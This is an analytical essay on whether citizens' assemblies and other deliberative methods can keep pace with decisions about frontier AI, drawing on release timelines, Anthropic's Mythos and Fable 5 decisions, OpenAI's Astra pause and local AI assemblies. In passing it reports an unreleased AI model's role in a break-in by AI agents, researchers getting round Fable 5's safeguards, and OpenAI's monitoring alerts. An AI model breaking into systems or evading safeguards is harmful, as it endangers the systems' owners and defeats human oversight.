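# Whether public deliberation can keep pace with decisions about AI development

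## What deliberative technology is and why it may be too slow

Deliberative technology means the methods and software that help large or representative groups deliberate and turn the result into something a decision-maker can use. The methods range from the courtroom jury to websites where thousands of people rate one another's opinions. Governments have mostly used them for matters such as town planning, health and infrastructure. More recently, researchers have proposed using them to let the public help govern artificial intelligence.

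A few companies and governments make the main choices about AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, decide what to build, how much testing is enough and when to release. The public can have a say only if it reaches a considered view before the developer acts and somebody then heeds it, and sceptics doubt that either will happen.

### One question put four ways

Deliberation is reasoned exchange in which people learn about a question, hear others' reasons and may change their minds before judging. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises governments on public participation, distinguishes it from debate, in which people try to win, and from bargaining, in which they trade concessions. The OECD also distinguishes it from dialogue, which aims at mutual understanding and need not end in a decision, and from opinion-giving,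 in which people state their views without first having to learn or listen.

Suppose a company has finished a powerful new model, and the question is whether it should release it.

An opinion poll would put the question to a random sample of perhaps a thousand people. If 58% said no, the company would know fairly accurately how the population would answer if asked without warning. Most respondents would never have heard of the model, and they would have little reason to read about it because one person's answer hardly affects the total. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* calls this "rational ignorance" and says that ordinary polls capture impressions of headlines.

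A vote would put the question to everyone eligible, and the result would settle it if someone could make the company comply. Voters might or might not study the safety tests. The ballot would fix the options in advance, so a voter who wanted the model released to hospitals first could not say so.

In a consultation, the company or a regulator would publish the plan and invite comments. Anyone could respond, but the OECD warns in its participation guidelines that in practice this favours established organisations with the time and staff to prepare a submission. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, add that commenters state their views without engaging with the alternatives, and that agencies struggle to find anything useful among many near-identical comments.

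A deliberation would bring a group together, show its members the test results, and let them question the company's engineers, its critics and people whose work or safety the model might affect. The members would then debate among themselves. They might vote at the end, but the OECD treats voting here as a step towards rough consensus, or as a fallback when consensus fails. The group produces a recommendation with reasons and often conditions. Much depends on the remit, meaning the question the group has to settle and the limits on its answer. A remit of "release, yes or no" would leave most of what the group had learned out of its recommendation.

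### The main methods

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines deliberative technology as tools and processes that help people deliberate with more collective intelligence and make deliberation practical at scale. Deliberation is hard to scale because the number of views grows with the number of participants. Ten people can hear each other out, but in a group of a few hundred, nobody has time to consider every view.

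One way around this is to use a small group that resembles the population. Sortition means choosing participants by lottery, usually with some balancing. In the two-stage version that the OECD recommends, a public authority sends between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to randomly chosen people. It then holds a second lottery among those who accept, to select a group that matches the population on traits such as age, gender and location. People who accept may well still differ from those who decline on traits the organisers don't balance, such as interest in politics.

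A citizens' assembly is a group of people, typically around 100, who deliberate on an issue and make recommendations or decisions. Members study the issue, consult experts and affected groups (some of whom they can request themselves), weigh options, and then decide which recommendations have majority support. Konya and colleagues say the meetings take five to thirty days, spread over weeks or months.

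The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend reading balanced briefing papers, talking in moderated small groups and hearing from competing experts, and then answers the same questionnaire. The result is a before and after percentage for each question, rather than a joint recommendation. The two percentages can differ widely. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, by Stanford University's figures, while support for South Korean nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. In London in 2010, the share of participants who wanted full disclosure of politicians' and officials' contacts with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%.

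Stanford, where Fishkin works, treats the second figure as what the whole public would conclude if it had the chance to think. That is an inference from a few hundred people, and news during the period could also change their opinions. Some organisers therefore also question non-participants again to separate the effect of the weekend from that of the news.

The other way to handle the problem of scale is to keep the large group and use software to limit how much each person has to read. In a collective dialogue, many people answer open questions online and rate one another's answers, and software finds statements with wide support. On the commercial platform Remesh, a moderator sends everyone a question, each participant writes one answer and votes on a random selection of other people's, and a statistical model estimates how participants would have voted on the answers they didn't see.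 A typical session lasts about an hour and has around thirty such rounds.

Polis, an open-source tool that looks for agreement between groups, usually runs for weeks or months. It sorts participants into two groups by how they vote, then scores each statement by multiplying its share of support in one group by its share in the other. A statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36 and ranks above one with 90% in one group and 20% in the other, which scores 0.18.

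Collective dialogue is the quickest of these methods but also the least clearly deliberative. Whether it counts as deliberation depends on how the organisers run it. People who type an answer and rate a few others without first learning about the issue are giving opinions in the OECD's sense. Good moderators send explanatory material between questions, but an hour is not long to take in the arguments for and against releasing an AI model.

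### Why advocates want it soon

Konya and colleagues want to align the future with "the will of humanity", which they define as everyone's considered preferences about possible futures, to the extent that those preferences would move people to act. Governments and firms would use deliberative technology to identify this will and build it into their decisions. Developers would use the technology to set the goals of AI systems.

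They also think now is the time to use these methods on powerful AI. In their view, deliberative methods already work inside large institutions, and AI will soon make them much better. Meanwhile, the race to superhuman AI has begun and may produce systems more powerful than any government or firm. They call this a "window of opportunity", which implies that the time to act is limited. The window is a judgment about where AI is heading rather than a measured interval, and they present their proposals as sketches or hypotheses.

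Some people favour the same tools out of a concern with defence. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, ahead of those that do harm or concentrate power. He includes Polis because it can help communities reach good judgments more readily, without a central authority deciding for them. He also likens Polis to Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts and has to keep working while people try to abuse it.

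Buterin found the reply from AI safety researchers most compelling. They said that if AI matches human abilities in three years and superintelligence follows three years later, there isn't time to build all these beneficial technologies first, so someone will also have to slow down the dangerous ones.

### The sceptical argument

That reply is about time. A separate doubt concerns power, and people often run the two together. Two terms help to keep them apart. The decision window is the time between the moment a choice can usefully be discussed and the moment someone makes it or it becomes costly to reverse. Process time runs from commissioning a deliberation to having a result that a decision-maker must answer or carry out. The sceptical argument then has four premises:

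1. The decisions that matter fall in windows shorter than sound deliberation needs.
2. Nobody can shorten deliberation to fit those windows without losing what makes it worth having.
3. Nobody can slow or schedule AI decisions to fit deliberation.
4. Even a timely public judgment has no authority over the firms and states that decide.

The conclusion is that better deliberative tools will not strengthen the governance of AI.

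Many supporters of deliberation accept some version of premise 1. *The Last Vote* (2025), a proposal for democratic oversight of language models, lists the gap between rapid AI development and slower deliberation among its unsolved problems. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) predicts that AI actors will operate much faster than human regulators can respond. Even when Konya and colleagues imagine an ideal institution designed from scratch, they give urgent decisions to an executive that need not ask citizens first. The OECD tells governments to involve citizens only when there is enough time and the decision is still open, which would rule out deliberation in the cases that worry the sceptic.

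The Collingridge dilemma, which *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) brings up, is also a structural reason to expect short decision windows. People struggle to foresee a technology's risks until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to regulate. The window therefore opens late, because at first nobody knows what there is to discuss, and closes early, because the product has spread. These expectations are about speed in general and do not establish how many weeks a developer takes over a particular release.

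Enríquez and colleagues state premise 2 most plainly. They want AI to support deliberation among very large numbers of people, yet they call deliberation "inherently slow". People need time to understand unfamiliar views, revise their own and find terms they can accept, and cutting this work short prevents the changes of mind that give deliberation its democratic value. They therefore argue that AI should make information easier to reach but leave the thinking to people. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives the example of 50,000 public responses rushed through an AI system in forty-eight hours to meet a government deadline. The report might look tidy, but nobody would have done the slow, repeated reading that helps people understand one another's reasoning.

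Practitioners' standards also suggest that deliberation needs some minimum amount of time. OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, which draws on close to 300 cases, calls for at least four full days in person. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) likewise lists the time that assemblies and deliberative polls demand of participants among their limitations. None of this shows that the minimum is months, and four days of meetings is much less. Organisers also spend much of the process on tasks other than deliberation, such as sending invitations.

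Buterin gives the usual argument for premise 3, which is that outside a totalitarian world, holding technology back is unstable because whoever cheats most and finds deniable ways to advance will get ahead. *Full-Stack Alignment* makes a similar point about countries, which may struggle to compete if they keep to human decision-making cycles. But Buterin stops well short of premise 3. Buterin says nuclear non-proliferation has held so far and, if liability rules proved too weak, would favour a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Such a cut would be a drastic form of pacing, meaning a deliberate limit on how fast AI capabilities advance.

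Premise 4 is about who makes the decision. A company's leadership can usually decide on a release without anyone else's approval. Konya and colleagues expect people who hold power inside institutions to obstruct deliberative systems, because any power the public gains would be taken from them. Weinberg thinks the tools already exist and the remaining constraints are "political and bureaucratic". Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European AI policy experts in mid-2024, very few of them from industry, and the panel considered greater citizen participation desirable but less probable and feasible. Under the OECD's good practice, an authority that commissions a deliberation need only commit publicly to responding to the recommendations or acting on them, and a developer that has not commissioned one has not made even that commitment.

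### How the premises fit together

The first three premises amount to a single claim about timing only when combined. T is the shortest time in which deliberation still works, and W is the longest decision window anyone can arrange. A public judgment can arrive in time whenever T ≤ W, so the sceptic has to show that T > W.

Suppose a sound assembly takes six months and a company plans to release its model in six weeks. If the company's plan has already been open to discussion for eight months, premise 1 fails, because an assembly could have fitted into that time. If a six-week assembly works just as well, premise 2 fails. If a law obliges the company to wait, premise 3 fails. Any one of these would allow enough time for an assembly, so the sceptic needs all three premises to hold for the same decision.

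Premise 4 does not depend on deliberation being slow. Even if the assembly finishes a month early and recommends against release, a company with unilateral authority can release the model anyway, and the outcome is the same as if the assembly had never met. This assumes that advice without authority changes nothing, which is too strong. Companies sometimes give way to avoid embarrassment or to stay on good terms with a regulator, and there are several levels of authority between being heard and deciding. But a company that follows public advice only when it suits the company still controls the decision.

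The advocate therefore has more to prove than the sceptic, and must refute both premise 4 and at least one of the timing premises for the same decision. Faster software helps only against premise 2. A program that mediates discussion might cut process time from months to days but leave the company as free as it was before. However, the premises may hold for some decisions and not others. They look much stronger for a release date next month than for a standing rule about which risks a developer may take, where the window could be a year or more.

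### An objection to lotteries

Some political scientists think this discussion assumes the wrong kind of public. Deliberation by sortition, they argue, treats citizens as disinterested individuals who reason together for a while and go home. In real politics, people form their views inside lasting groups such as parties, unions, congregations and movements, and they accept losing because the same groups will meet again and they may win next time. An assembly dissolves once it has reported, so nobody remains to bargain over its recommendations or punish a government that shelves them.

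The long fight over how to allocate donor kidneys in the United States is one of their examples. Doctors and scientists dominated the design of the new formula at first, but later had to work with patients and donor families. Agreement took a decade, and not everyone liked the result, but most people involved could accept it. Another example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres and child-care providers. The US Supreme Court's decision to overturn the constitutional right to abortion in 2022 angered some of its members and pleased others. Its leaders, who already met every month and were used to negotiating with each other, kept the coalition together. In 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority.

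Organised publics avoid some of the problems raised in the sceptical argument but not others. They can take a decade to form, far longer than any assembly takes. Once formed, they can respond quickly, and they have the votes and staying power that an assembly lacks according to premise 4. But they represent only the people who joined. When anyone can take part, participants are disproportionately older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban, according to research the OECD cites, and organisers use lotteries to correct for this. The critics still see a supporting role for citizens' juries, and a company would probably find an assembly's recommendation harder to ignore if an organised constituency supported it.

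## How quickly decisions about frontier AI are made

People who call AI decisions fast may mean that the decisions are made often, that each takes little time, that outsiders have little time to discuss them, or that nobody can undo them. The sceptic's first premise is about the time outsiders have for discussion, but the evidence given for it is often about one of the other three senses, and the same decision can be very fast in one sense but not in another.

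The frontier developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, twelve days after its previous flagship model. Anthropic had been using a model of the same class internally for fifteen weeks, so it had much longer than twelve days to consider releasing one. The public had known for nine weeks that Anthropic had such a model. Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for every customer in one evening. Only the nine weeks resembles a period for public deliberation, and even that is a generous description, because people who wanted to discuss the release did not know when it would come.

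### How often developers release models

Anthropic launched eleven models between late September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about one a month, according to its *Release notes* (2026). Several were smaller or cheaper versions, so the table below includes only flagships. The Google dates come from AIScroll's *Google's Next Gemini Looks Imminent* (2026), an unofficial page. The dates for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, come from Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

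| Developer | Model | Release | Days since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
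| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (vetted partners only) | late June 2026 | |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | about 70 |

The median gap between Anthropic's model releases is ten weeks. OpenAI released models at a similar pace in 2025, with GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Google's releases have been less regular. In late July 2026, five months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9to5Google's *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, teases Gemini 4* (2026) reported that the next Pro model was not yet out. Gemini 4 models were available by early December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

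Ten weeks is not much time to convene an assembly about a particular model. The same question comes up with each release, though. If an assembly took six months to recommend a rule about what a developer must show before releasing a model, it would miss two or three of Anthropic's flagships, but the rule could still apply to all the later ones. How much that helps depends on how quickly the rule goes out of date. A rule about chatbots that give bad medical advice would have been little use in April 2026, when the worry was a model that could break into computer systems.

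### Mythos and Astra

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), an online profile of the model. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model generally, and it gave access only to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Its reason, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, was that the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

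Anthropic therefore had up to six weeks of internal use in which to decide. The public had at most twelve days, and only because information about the model leaked. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), a vendor's blog post, dates the leak to 26 March.

The later decision to release a model of this class to everyone was slower and more visible. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. Anyone who followed the news in April could have asked what those safeguards should achieve before a general release. But as late as 13 May, Build Fast with AI could report only speculation about the release date.

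In August, OpenAI made a much faster decision about its Astra model. After several days of tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. In its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its precautions for dangerous models, "critical" covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced more safety testing and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

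The slowdown was brief. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. Two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days. An assembly commissioned on the day of that announcement, 7 August, would probably still have been inviting participants.

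OpenAI also had to decide whether to go on training. It disclosed on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, so the public had ten days to discuss whether it should, and nobody outside OpenAI knew that the period would be so short. This decision may have mattered more than the release date, because OpenAI says that a model with these abilities can cause harm during development.

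### Whether a release can be undone

A decision to release a model can be revisited for as long as it is easy to reverse, so how easily a developer can withdraw a model matters as much as how quickly it launches one. Customers use Fable 5 and Astra on computers that the developer or its partners control. Anthropic could therefore withdraw Fable 5 in an evening, and a public judgment three months after the launch could still have led to new limits or a withdrawal.

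Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot take them back, because anyone can copy them and run the model without the developer. Public deliberation can therefore affect the decision only before the release. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that OpenAI postponed such a release for more safety tests a week before it was due.

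Hosted models can be withdrawn, which leaves some time for public deliberation after a launch, but withdrawing them becomes harder as businesses build products on them and users come to rely on them. Anthropic objected to the government's intervention in June partly because Fable 5 was a commercial product used by hundreds of millions of people. Switching off a model also does not undo attacks that someone has already carried out with it.

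### Governments can move faster still

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

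Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws and that the method exposed nothing dangerous. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government, which had decided on the restrictions in an evening, did lift them on 30 June, after eighteen days. According to Sobhan, the Commerce Secretary's letter listed what Anthropic had agreed to in return, including cooperation with the government on protocols for future models.

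Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. Part of the argument over it was about the decision window, the time developers could give the government access to a model before other trusted partners got it. The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using the scheme as a licensing requirement.

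The 30-day review comes before the model is released to trusted partners. Just Security points out that some press reports wrongly described it as coming before release to the public. The partners may then have the model to themselves for an indefinite period, so the gap before a public release could be much longer than a month. During that gap, the government would be examining the model under nondisclosure requirements.

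The order nearly failed. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount how the White House called off the first signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, after a former adviser telephoned the president. They blame the cancellation on the lack of any reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI. Their complaint differs from the sceptic's, because nothing about the technology required the president to decide that morning. He signed a revised order twelve days later.

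The US military has made rapid adoption of AI a policy. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Vendors' ability to support this is to be a primary criterion in future purchases. The department also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI systems behave as intended. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute.

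In *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay for Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Enow (2026) asks whether democracies can keep up with authoritarian states that skip debate and judicial review. She says China could choose a new surveillance model on Monday and have it running nationwide by Friday, but she gives no case of this happening. She proposes that elected representatives set broad limits and that expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit. She is also reassured that the 30-day mandate operates within existing law. It does, but many of the checks that slow deployment are internal rules, which the new board can waive.

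The 30-day rule leaves very little time to discuss each deployment. But the rule has been public since January, and a later Secretary could change it. A citizens' assembly could spend several months considering whether the military should adopt new models that quickly and still report while the rule was in force.

### Decisions that take longer

The industry's best-known fast decision was OpenAI's board dismissing the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The employees could force a reversal that quickly because they were already organised and OpenAI could not operate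 without them, neither of which was true of the public.

The board could dismiss Altman because OpenAI's founders had set it up years earlier as a non-profit, whose board kept control of the business that later grew up inside it. Changing that arrangement took ten months. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have ended the non-profit's control. Former employees and civic groups objected publicly, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan. In May 2025, OpenAI said that it had listened to civic leaders and both attorneys general, and that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed a revised restructuring in October. The public had time to object, but it is hard to tell how much the objections mattered by themselves.

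Data centres take longer still. At Abilene in Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, construction began in June 2024 and the first computers were running about a year later. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. Developers usually need land, power and local permits, so residents often hear about a project well before it opens. Decisions to build data centres are also among the hardest to reverse, because a company that has spent billions on one will want to use it. To influence how much computing power goes into AI, the public would have to start before construction.

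Safety frameworks last for years too. OpenAI first published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023, 32 months before the night its staff applied it to Astra. Nobody could have held an assembly that night, but at any time since 2023 one could have considered what a company should do when it can't rule out a dangerous capability. The same goes for the written principles that guide how models behave. Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. OpenAI published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and has revised it several times.

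These documents stay in force for a long time, though a company can rewrite one in a week. There is also a real argument against settling them early. Dario Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that when Anthropic set itself fixed safety requirements for future models, the ones that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of its compliance effort, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. An assembly that met in 2023 might have made the same mistake. This counts against a detailed checklist more than against a judgment about how much risk is acceptable or who should have to approve a release, because such a judgment depends less on the details of the next model.

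### Amodei's mismatch of timescales

A June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is mainly about how much faster AI moves than government. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to pass a law. Four years before the essay, he writes, AI models could hardly program, but they now write most of the code at leading AI developers. If progress continues for another year or two, he expects what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

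He thinks governments have a reason to be slow, since they hold grave powers and should usually use them carefully. He also does not think they should simply have acted sooner. In 2023 and 2024, it was unclear what form the risks would take, so Anthropic supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests. By 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, including a government power to block unsafe models, and that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind.

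Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that set this pace, and it launched Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the month of the essay. A forecast that AI will soon be immensely powerful also helps a company that sells it, and testing rules might suit a large developer better than a small one. But his proposals would let the government block Anthropic's own products. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he and Altman both called for slower progress in September.

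Even if Amodei is right about the speed, his comparison is with Congress. A law can take years because legislators disagree, bargain and wait for elections, and a citizens' assembly does none of that. By Amodei's account, the risks became undeniable in the months before he wrote, and the most powerful systems might be a year or two away. That leaves perhaps one to two years for a public judgment about the general rules, which may be long enough for an assembly even if it is too short for Congress. But if the assembly's judgment isn't binding until a new law passes, the legislature's delay is added to the assembly's time, and Amodei's comparison applies again.

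### How secrecy shortens the window

Outsiders can't discuss a decision until they hear of it, so the longer a developer keeps it private, the less time they have. Anthropic had 42 days between first using Mythos Preview internally and announcing it. The public learned of it through a leak after 30 days, which left 12 days for discussion before the announcement. Without the leak, there would have been none, and someone reading the announcement could easily have concluded that Anthropic decided overnight.

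OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a break-in by AI agents in July, but it did not disclose the pause until August, after it had ended. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, played a key role in the break-in and that the company has since deactivated it. People outside the company had no chance to discuss whether it should build or test that model. Governments also keep secrets. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

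Some of this secrecy is justified. If Anthropic had published the flaws that Mythos Preview found before software makers could fix them, criminals could have exploited those flaws. Companies also worry about competitors. But a developer can disclose that its model has a certain kind of ability, and that it is deciding how to respond, without explaining how to attack anything. OpenAI did this with Astra the day after it reached its conclusion. If Anthropic had done the same in late February, the public would have had about six weeks before the decision on Mythos Preview and fifteen before the release of Fable 5. Whether that is enough depends on how long deliberation takes, but the timing of disclosure, rather than the technology, limited the time available in this case.

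### Decisions made in days, months and years

The table below sorts the decisions by how long they took or, for standing rules, how long they stay open to debate. It also shows how long outsiders had beforehand.

| Timescale | Decision | Public notice | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, November 2023 | None | Within five days |
| | US government restricts Fable 5, June 2026 | None | After 18 days |
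| | OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | None | Release 27 days later |
| | OpenAI restarts its largest training run, August 2026 | 10 days | Possible, at the cost of further delay |
| Months | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 days, through a leak | Anthropic can widen access |
| | Anthropic releases Fable 5, June 2026 | Nine weeks, with no date | Possible in an evening, but costly |
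| | OpenAI changes its corporate structure, 2024–2025 | Ten months | Difficult |
| Years | Companies build large data centres | Often a year or more | Very costly once built |
| | Developers set safety frameworks and written principles | Open to debate since 2023 or 2024 | Easy for the developer |

The sceptic is right that public deliberation is too slow for decisions made in days. Any method that includes learning and discussion is unlikely to fit between a worrying test result in the evening and an announcement the next morning. Deliberation may keep pace with decisions that take months, depending on how early developers disclose them and how quickly organisers can work. For decisions that take years, the sceptic seems to be wrong, although the public has to start deliberating well before the issue makes headlines.

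Many of the fastest decisions also apply a rule made earlier. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its highest-priority alert about a model, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI could not consult the public in that time, but it could have done so before choosing the time limit, the kinds of behaviour that set off an alert, or the rule that staff pause when in doubt.

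## How long public deliberation takes and which steps can be shortened

A citizens' assembly may meet for only four to seven days, yet the whole process can take a year. Much of the remaining time goes to administration, which organisers can speed up without giving participants less time to deliberate. So even if assemblies as governments run them today are too slow for AI decisions, assemblies designed to be quick might not be.

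### The steps of an assembly

An authority first has to agree to hold the assembly and respond to it. *Before the Assembly*, a practical guide from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes assemblies, allows at least two months for this and for designing the process. In that time the authority seeks support from several parties, defines the remit and chooses an independent organisation to run the meetings, usually through a formal tender. Experts with different views also have to prepare the evidence for members to study.

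Recruitment can take another two months. Software can run the lotteries in moments, but people need time to open a letter and decide whether to give up several weekends, and organisers have to replace those who drop out.

Members learn about the issue, discuss it and draft recommendations only after that. The OECD's minimum for this is four full days, but the number of weeks depends on how organisers space them. In Fort Collins, Colorado, an assembly deliberated for 30 hours on the future of a city site between 12 April and 4 May 2025, according to the Hughes Civic Assembly's *Final Report* (2025). In nearby Boulder, 43 people discussed neighbourhood planning on seven Saturdays between May and October, according to the City of Boulder. Boulder's members had somewhat more meeting time, but their process took longer mainly because of the gaps between meetings.

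Publishing the result can be quick. Fort Collins released the first version of its report on the last day of meetings and added voting results and explanations five days later. Boulder's members did not present their recommendations until 11 December, more than a month after their last meeting.

The official response is often slower. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, DemocracyNext's chief executive, Claudia Chwalisz, writes that officials traditionally take months to respond before passing recommendations to civil servants. Process time, as defined earlier, ends once a decision-maker has to answer, so it excludes these months, but a company could release its model while a government is working on its reply. Implementation may then take much longer or never happen. British Columbia's 2004 assembly of 160 citizens spent months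 designing a new voting system, but its proposal fell just short of the 60% it needed in a referendum.

| Step | Time | What takes up the time |
|---|---|---|
| Securing a mandate and framing the remit | At least two months | Negotiation, tenders and design |
| Recruiting by lottery | Up to two months | Post, replies and replacements |
| Learning, discussion and drafting | Four to seven days of meetings, over two weeks to five months | Reading, listening and reconsidering, with gaps between meetings |
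| Publishing the report | From the same day to about three months | Editing |
| Official response | Often months | Official review and political negotiation |
| Implementation | No fixed limit | Legislation and spending |

Some of these steps can overlap. For instance, experts can prepare the evidence while the letters are in the post. In Montrose, Colorado, the research, recruitment, deliberation and reporting for an assembly on childcare took 12 weeks, according to ICMA (2026), an association of local government managers. But the organisers had already spent months getting to know local leaders and residents, and they chose childcare partly because others had done much of the groundwork. Twelve weeks is therefore a fair estimate of how long an assembly takes once people trust the organisers and agree on the topic.

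### Snohomish County, Washington

Snohomish County, home to over 870,000 people in the Seattle metropolitan area, held an assembly in 2026 on how its government should use AI. The county council voted 3–1 for the process in July 2025, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Civic Genius, the non-profit programme that ran it, planned to send invitations in February and hold meetings in April and May. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives the actual start as the weekend of 2 May, and members finished on 7 June. They presented their report on 8 July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, and the council had agreed in advance to respond to it.

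The process therefore took about a year, including six days of meetings for members. About seven months passed between the vote and the planned invitations. The organisers say that news reports about city officials using ChatGPT prompted the choice of topic. Those reports came out in late August, after the council's vote, so the work on AI may have started a little later than July.

Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters. To reach people without permanent addresses, it also delivered 250 by hand to social services and care providers. It recruited 40 residents and offered each $500 for about 40 hours. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says all 40 deliberated, but Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 attended the first day and 29 of them stayed to make the final recommendations.

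On the first weekend, members questioned experts and reviewed a list of the AI tools the county already used, which surprised some of them. On the second, they acted out scenes such as a heart-attack victim calling an automated emergency line that was slow to understand, then pinned their proposals to the walls for others to comment on. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time. Others thought 5% was a better limit.

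The third weekend ended with several hours of anonymous voting. Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that 35 of more than 50 proposals reached the required 80% support. Among other things, members wanted the county to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system, to have an employee check any automated outcome that harms someone, and to set up an oversight board to handle issues nobody had yet thought of. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments or job categories failed with 79% support.

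Some members changed their minds. One told KNKX that she had arrived hoping to stop everything and came to see how AI could help with translation (*Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, 2026). A software engineer who had arrived wanting the county to get the most out of AI said he now thought more about its social effects. These are two people's own accounts, but they describe the kind of reconsidering the meetings are for.

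The council's response was due to take longer. The Herald had reported in January that the council would hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would adopt and why. Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council had recognised the assembly's work within days of receiving the report, but this did not include the reasoned answer that members were expecting. Jared Mead, one of the two councillors who sponsored the assembly, had already told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything.

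### French-speaking Switzerland

A Swiss assembly covered a much broader subject in four days. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to the Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 offered to attend all four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them by weighted lottery.

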